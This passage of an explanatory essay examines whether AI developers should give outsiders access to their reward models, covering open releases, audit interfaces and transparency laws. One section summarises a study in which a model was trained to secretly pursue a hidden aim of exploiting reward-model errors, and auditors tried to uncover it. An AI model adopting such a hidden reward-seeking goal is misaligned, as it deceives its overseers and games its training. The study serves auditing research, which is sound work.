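Skywork's approach works less well for matters of taste. The labellers prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs, skipped those they couldn't decide, and followed written guidelines instead of their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority views, and they cite other researchers' finding that more data improves reward models on objective questions but not on subjective ones. Public data can apparently produce excellent reward models for correctness, safety and relevance, but it is less clear that it can do so for humour or tone.

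The models are free to download. Skywork's July 2025 announcement links to the models, a code page and the technical report, but not to SynPref-40M. The report explains the method in unusual detail, so other developers can follow it. They could also gather most of the 40 million pairs again from the same public sources, but they would have to repeat the nine months of human checking.

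## Who can use the best reward models, and what their secrecy costs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the reward models behind their chatbots private. Outsiders can use several substitutes, some very good, but these can't show what the training of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude rewarded. The table shows who could use what at the end of 2026.

| Reward model or judge | Who can use it | What outsiders can inspect |
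|---|---|---|
| Private reward models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The companies themselves | Only the finished chatbots |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) | Anyone with a good graphics card | Weights and a detailed account of the method |
| Reward models from the Allen Institute for AI | Anyone, though the largest need a server | Weights and training recipes |
| Nvidia's judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) | Anyone with at least eight top-end chips | Weights, recipe and an earlier version of the preference data |
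| Closed chatbots prompted to act as judges | Customers in supported countries, within the terms of use | Verdicts and written reasons |
| Fine-tuning services | Customers who supply their own grader | The customer's grader, but not the company's rewards |

In 2025, OpenAI opened a service in which the customer writes a grader, such as a program or a set of instructions for an AI judge, and OpenAI trains one of its models to score well on it. Customers get reinforcement learning without owning the computers it runs on, but they still have to work out what to reward.

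### What open releases include

Developers can publish a chatbot's weights without publishing the reward model used to train it. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026, Nvidia released more than most developers do, publishing the base model, the finished chatbot and the reward model it had used for RLHF. According to the model card (Nvidia, 2026), the reward model takes a conversation and two possible answers. It scores each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then rates the pair from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The licence allows commercial use.

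Nvidia also published the prompts for each stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s reinforcement learning, including the RLHF stage, according to the model's guide. The launch settings use the released judge by default, so outsiders can, in principle, repeat the RLHF stage with the same judge.

Nvidia lists one version of the judge's preference data among its public datasets, alongside HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, but it trained the released judge on an updated version that the model card describes as planned for release. For the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia trained the judge on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and a commercially usable part of an Arena dataset.

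Even with permission to use a model, a research group may not be able to afford to run it. Nvidia's judge needs at least eight H200 chips or sixteen H100s, and its sample code allows up to 24,576 tokens per verdict. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model outputs a single number and needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one good graphics card. Most university groups could run thousands of tests on the Skywork model, but many would have to rent hardware to run a few on Nvidia's.

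The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published both reward models and preference data. *SteerRM* (2026) used several open reward models, including one from Ai2's Tülu 3 project and one from RewardBench 2, to locate the internal features that respond to formatting. Researchers can't do this through an interface that returns only scores. For the more recent Olmo 3, Ai2 released the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in training, along with intermediate versions of the model. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on those pairs with DPO, so anyone who downloads the versions from before and after that stage can compute the model's implicit reward.

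DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers during training, so people who download the chatbot also get something close to its final judge. They would still need the rubrics to reproduce the rewards, because the same judge can reach opposite verdicts under different rubrics.

Other open releases focus on tasks with clearer results. Reflection AI's Beam, a model for coding and agent tasks, learned from more than 100 million graded attempts. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report and the company's safety tests as planned releases, but not a reward model. Later that month, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had released the weights and recipes.

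### How far a small open reward model can go

Amazon researchers have tested an open reward model in a full modern pipeline (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*). They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages without buying any new human labels. The last stage was RLHF, with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a penalty for overlong answers.

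This stage used a free reward model about a thirteenth of the chatbot's size. It raised the chatbot's win rate against an old version of GPT-4, as judged by Claude, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the maths and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

The results depended on the choice of prompts, though. With unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's old helpfulness and harmlessness data, the chatbot got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score these more complex requests, so they also left agent tasks and prompts with complicated constraints out of this stage.

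The finished chatbot still trailed the developer's own version of GLM-4.5-Air on creative writing, 53.0% to 60.3%. The developer may have had a better reward for style, or may just have trained its version differently. Chang and colleagues hadn't tried a reward model tuned for style.

### Renting a judge

Closed chatbots are better than open models at judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. *OSReward* (2026) compares judges on such tasks and cites about 90% accuracy as a common minimum for using a judge in training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 just behind. The larger open models, such as Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 4.8.

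The paper concludes that no judge is both reliable and open. By the paper's own standard, arguably no closed judge was reliable either. The 4-point gap is also small enough that newer open models may have caught up since July.

People who pay to use a closed chatbot also depend on its owner's terms. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using it anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, including some in which Claude graded answers against rubrics and so functioned as a reward model. These are accusations against competitors, and Anthropic doesn't connect the grades to any particular DeepSeek model. If the accusations are accurate, a leading developer found a closed chatbot useful enough as a judge to break the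 rules to use it.

### The argument for access

In a 2023 Interconnects post, Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward model. He called the reward model a "critical filter" between the base model and the user, and the only part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never had substantial access to. In early 2024, he reported in Interconnects that he could find only about ten open reward models that ran, none of them from the top companies. Open reward models are now plentiful, so the argument today is mostly about the private ones.

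A reward model may strongly influence only some of what a chatbot does. In Amazon's pipeline, the Skywork model had no part in the first seven stages, which taught the chatbot to reason, write code, follow instructions and use tools. It had a large effect on creative writing and almost none on the monitored maths tests. If the big companies' pipelines are similar, their reward models matter most for tone, style and open-ended advice. Users also have the fewest ways to check answers in those areas.

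Reinforcement learning does not always extract all the information from the reward model, although Lambert's post says it is known to. In the forecasting study described earlier, formatting and length shifted only part of the way that theory predicts for a fully trained policy. A bias in the reward model pushes the chatbot toward that bias, but how far the chatbot moves depends on the length and strength of training.

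Lambert gives the example of an earlier study, which found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that the advice influenced users' judgement. He thought the reward model was probably inconsistent in the same way. He may be right, but the inconsistency could also come from the base model or from randomness in how a chatbot picks its words. Anyone with access to the reward model could score the conflicting pieces of advice and see whether one consistently scored higher.

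A scalar reward model is well suited to tests like this. Researchers can give it any text, including text the chatbot would never write, and the same text gets the same score every time. They don't have to work around refusals or interpret a written answer. Christian and colleagues could score a whole vocabulary because each test took one short calculation.

AI judges are harder to study because their verdicts depend on their instructions. In an example from the model card for Nvidia's judge, a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says the chatbot has no live data, and the other describes typical temperatures. The judge normally compares answers for general helpfulness, which could favour the second answer. The example adds a principle that the answer should say the chatbot has no live data, which favours the first. Anyone studying what such a judge rewarded in training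 would need the principles as well as the weights.

### What the finished chatbot reveals

Since anyone can talk to ChatGPT, it might seem unnecessary to see its reward model. The formula for the best policy shows why the chatbot is an incomplete substitute. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives

r(A) − r(B) = β · ( log[ π(A) / π(B) ] − log[ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] )

where π is the finished chatbot and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The unknown constant for the prompt cancels out, as it does in DPO. To work out the difference in reward, an outsider therefore needs the odds of A against B both before and after training.

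Suppose a chatbot is five times as likely to give an answer that opens with praise (A) as the same answer without the praise (B). The table shows what this could mean.

| Odds of A against B before training | Odds after training | Reward gap | What the reward model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5 to 1 | +2.3β | Praise |
| 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 0 | Neither |
| 50 to 1 | 5 to 1 | −2.3β | No praise |

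A user sees the same chatbot in all three cases. In the last case, though, the reward model has been reducing flattery, so the company would need to look for the source of the flattery in the earlier training data.

If a company published the probabilities from both versions of its chatbot, outsiders could roughly estimate the reward gaps. They would need to know β, and their calculation would assume that training reached the best possible policy. It would also recover only the combined effect of every reward used between the two versions.

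Testing a chatbot reveals least about how its reward model scores answers the chatbot almost never gives. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a kind of answer that appears once in a million replies. Testers would have to read a million replies, on average, to see one. With access to the reward model, they could write such an answer themselves and score it once, although they would still have to think of it or find it with a search algorithm.

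If a reward model overrates a rare answer, further training can make that answer common. Lambert and colleagues note that a company may reuse a private reward model to train its next chatbot. Outsiders can attack the current chatbot and report what they find, even if the company tells them nothing about its own tests. They can't do this with the private reward model, so a flaw in it could go unreported until a later chatbot has learned to exploit it.

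Secrecy can also make published results hard to interpret. Lambert noted in 2023 that OpenAI could have raised GPT-4's benchmark scores by using a reward model to pick the best of several answers. He had no evidence that it did. If a company did this with a private reward model, customers who got one answer per question would see worse results than the published ones, and outsiders could not work out why.

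### Auditing with and without the training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to the value of access. They trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

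Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the aim.

This result is consistent with the case for access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the contest can't show which of the two they needed. Searching the data was also more useful than it would usually be, because some documents described the supposed errors in plain English. A company's real preference data consists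 of pairs of answers with labels, so it wouldn't include a document explaining that labellers prefer long answers.

None of the teams had a reward model to query, because the errors were invented for the experiment. The study therefore supports giving auditors a chatbot's weights and training data, but it doesn't show how much access to the chatbot's reward model would help them.

Work on Olmo 3 gives some idea of what auditors can do with real preference data. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, investigated what preference training had taught the chatbot. Its researchers wrote that "A preference dataset is effectively 'programming' the model", but that nobody can read those instructions by looking through the pairs. Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, reports that Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate versions, training recipes and evaluations for this.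 Ai2 has an interest in showing that its openness is useful, but the point seems sound. Researchers who have only the final chatbot can't tell which habits appeared during preference training and which were already there.

### Would access help rivals copy the product?

Lambert guessed that companies either thought nobody would use an interface to their reward models or feared that competitors would use one to reproduce their products. A competitor with unlimited access to a private reward model could copy it by training another model on its labels, as Gao and colleagues effectively did inside OpenAI when they trained their proxies on a gold reward model's labels.

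The copy would have its own flaws, and a chatbot trained on it could over-optimise sooner than one trained on the original. But the competitor would still have saved most of the cost of human labelling. It might also gain what the company had learned from millions of its users, which is hard to buy.

In reply, Lambert argued that reward models seemed to carry less commercial risk than chatbots, because people were already using GPT-4 and Claude to write training examples and rank answers. Chatbots have become much better judges since then, which strengthens his argument, because a company that sells access to a strong chatbot is already selling access to a fairly good reward model.

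A company that released its reward model couldn't assume it would be of little use to competitors whose chatbots have a different lineage. Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reward model works best with a chatbot of the same lineage, but Amazon's results don't. The Skywork model that Chang and colleagues used was built on Qwen, and it worked well enough with a chatbot built on GLM.

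The commercial objection is strongest against publishing the weights of a current reward model. It is weaker against allowing small-scale access or publishing a retired reward model. A company could publish the reward model used to train a chatbot it no longer sells, and researchers could compare its scores with the chatbot's known habits. Competitors would learn less from an old reward model, but still something, especially if the company had reused most of the data for its successor.

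### Could people misuse a published reward model?

If anybody can download a reward model, anybody can optimise against it. An inexperienced developer might train on it for too long and release a worse chatbot. Existing open reward models already carry this risk, and most of the harm falls on the developer, who can catch the problem before release by testing the chatbot's other abilities. Chang and colleagues ran such tests and so noticed the damage from their first choices of prompts.

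Publication could also attract people who want their own text to score well, much as website owners try to rank highly in search results. They would have little opportunity during reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, not documents from the internet. The risk would be greater where a company uses the same reward model to select training documents or to choose between answers for customers, since a person who knew the scores could write promotional text that passed the filter. One solution is to publish the reward model used in training and keep another hidden for testing. The hidden model would need different training data and preferably a different base model, or it would probably share the published model's mistakes.

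More worryingly, a developer could use a harmlessness reward model to train a chatbot to give dangerous answers. The reward model has learned to tell dangerous answers from safe ones, so the developer could reward the chatbot for low scores instead of high ones. Someone with an open chatbot and bad intentions has easier methods, such as fine-tuning on harmful examples. But a company's private reward model may have learned from expert comparisons on weapons or hacking that aren't available elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep such specialised models private, but a fairly weak one for hiding a reward model for ordinary helpfulness.

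### One reward model may give a false picture

Companies often combine several rewards, so publishing only one could mislead people about their combined effect. In the invented GPT-4o example, the primary reward discouraged flattery and the thumbs-up signal encouraged it. An auditor who saw only the primary reward would expect training to reduce flattery, even if the combined reward encouraged it.

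Training in stages causes a similar problem, because someone who examined only the Skywork model would learn nothing about the first seven stages of Amazon's pipeline, which used rewards such as unit tests, rubrics and checks on tool use.

This is a good objection to the idea that publishing a reward model is enough, but it is a weak reason for secrecy because the remedy is to publish more. Outsiders would need a list of the rewards, their weights and the training stages that used them. A company could publish that list without releasing any model, and it would make later findings about individual rewards easier to interpret.

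What else outsiders need depends on their question.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the reward model prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user? | Which of two answers scores higher |
| Will training make answers longer? | Scores, answers from the starting policy, and the weights of any other rewards |
| Why does the reward model like long answers? | Preference data and labelling instructions, or the model's internals |
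| Did the company train for too long? | Scores and an independent measure of quality at several points in training |

### An interface with a limit

The first question in the table can be answered with little access. Suppose a company lets a researcher use its reward model to compare 1,000 pairs of answers. If the model gives the higher score to the answer that agrees with the mistaken user in about half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. That is more than precise enough to distinguish the best and worst open models that Fein and colleagues tested, which were about 40 points apart.

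The same 1,000 comparisons would be a poor basis for copying the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. So it seems an interface could allow enough comparisons for auditing but too few to be much use for copying.

That figure shouldn't be taken as a safe limit, however. Competitors can now start from much better models than Gao and colleagues had, and they could use the comparisons to adjust a good open reward model instead of training a new one. If the interface returned exact scores, each query would reveal more than a choice between two answers. A cautious company could return only the choice, but then users couldn't measure the gaps between scores, which affect how training changes a chatbot.

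People could also pool their limits. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that many accounts with a limit of 1,000 each would yield 24 million comparisons. An interface would therefore need to check who its users are. Anthropic found that fraudulent users often exploited educational accounts and security research programmes, so it has already strengthened its checks on both, which also burdens honest researchers.

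Some useful tests need more queries than a small limit allows. Scoring every token in a Llama-based model's vocabulary as a separate reply takes at least 128,000 queries. Such short replies would be poor training material for a competitor, so a company could reasonably allow this test for approved researchers. It could also run the test itself and publish the highest and lowest scores, but readers would have to trust that it had left nothing out.

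Lambert argued that the company would benefit in return, because outside researchers would find weaknesses that its own staff had missed. Developers of open reward models already benefit in this way. Fein and colleagues, for example, found overcorrected length biases in several recent open models.

### Outside audits and written reports

A company that doesn't want to run a public interface could let auditors examine the reward model, the preference data and the training records on its own computers and publish their conclusions. This avoids most of the risk of copying and could answer every question in the table. But the company chooses the auditors and may restrict what they publish. The Marks study suggests testing auditors by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it.

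Written documentation takes even less effort. Lambert and colleagues recommend Reward Reports, a format that Gilbert and others developed for documenting reinforcement learning systems as their developers revise them. Their paper also raises questions that such a report could answer for a reward model, including who labelled the data and under what instructions, whether the developers treated disagreement between labellers as noise or as information, and whether they stopped training when independent tests gave the best results.

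The paper also suggests two tests whose results a company could publish in a page or two without revealing trade secrets. One compares the reward model's scores for potentially harmful texts with its scores for neutral ones. The other searches for strings of text that get unexpectedly high or low scores.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already describe how the companies want their chatbots to behave, a disclosure that Lambert and colleagues also asked for. But the reward models discussed in earlier sections often learned something different from what their developers intended, so these documents can't replace a report on the scores.

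Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to test, so they need a slightly different report. Lambert and colleagues warn that removing the reward model makes it harder to see which values the training has encoded. DPO developers would have to publish their preference data or the versions of their model from before and after training, as Ai2 does.

### What developers have to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the main independent measure of openness, scored 13 companies on 100 questions, none of which mentions reward models by name. The closest questions cover where new human-written data came from, what instructions its creators followed, how the company paid them, and what the model learned to do at each stage. A company could probably satisfy the last one by saying that it used RLHF to make the chatbot more helpful, without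 describing the reward model or its faults.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the questions and to how the researchers gathered the answers may account for part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Releasing weights didn't guarantee a good transparency score. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also warns against confusing openness with transparency, although it notes that developers of open models were more transparent on average in 2024.

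Developers' reports vary widely in how much they disclose. Chang and colleagues complain that the sections on later training often read more like a system card (the document companies publish about a model's abilities and risks) than a recipe, and omit the details another team would need most.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. Providers would find it hard to meet these requirements honestly without describing the rewards. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

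Developers of open models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Regulators could therefore know nothing about the reward model used to train a popular open chatbot unless its developer chose to describe it.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available in the state to post summaries of their training datasets, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover preference data. It doesn't require anyone to publish the preference comparisons or test what a reward model learned from them. The state's newer Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act focuses on catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to produce information about ordinary flattery or padding.

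Summaries of training data also tend to emphasise the largest sources, and one that ranked sources by volume could easily leave out preference data, which is tiny. HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the largest public sets of human preferences. Chang and colleagues count about 810 tokens in the two answers of a typical pair, so the whole dataset contains roughly 33 million tokens of answers. That would be about 0.0002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data listed for Nvidia's judge and its base model.
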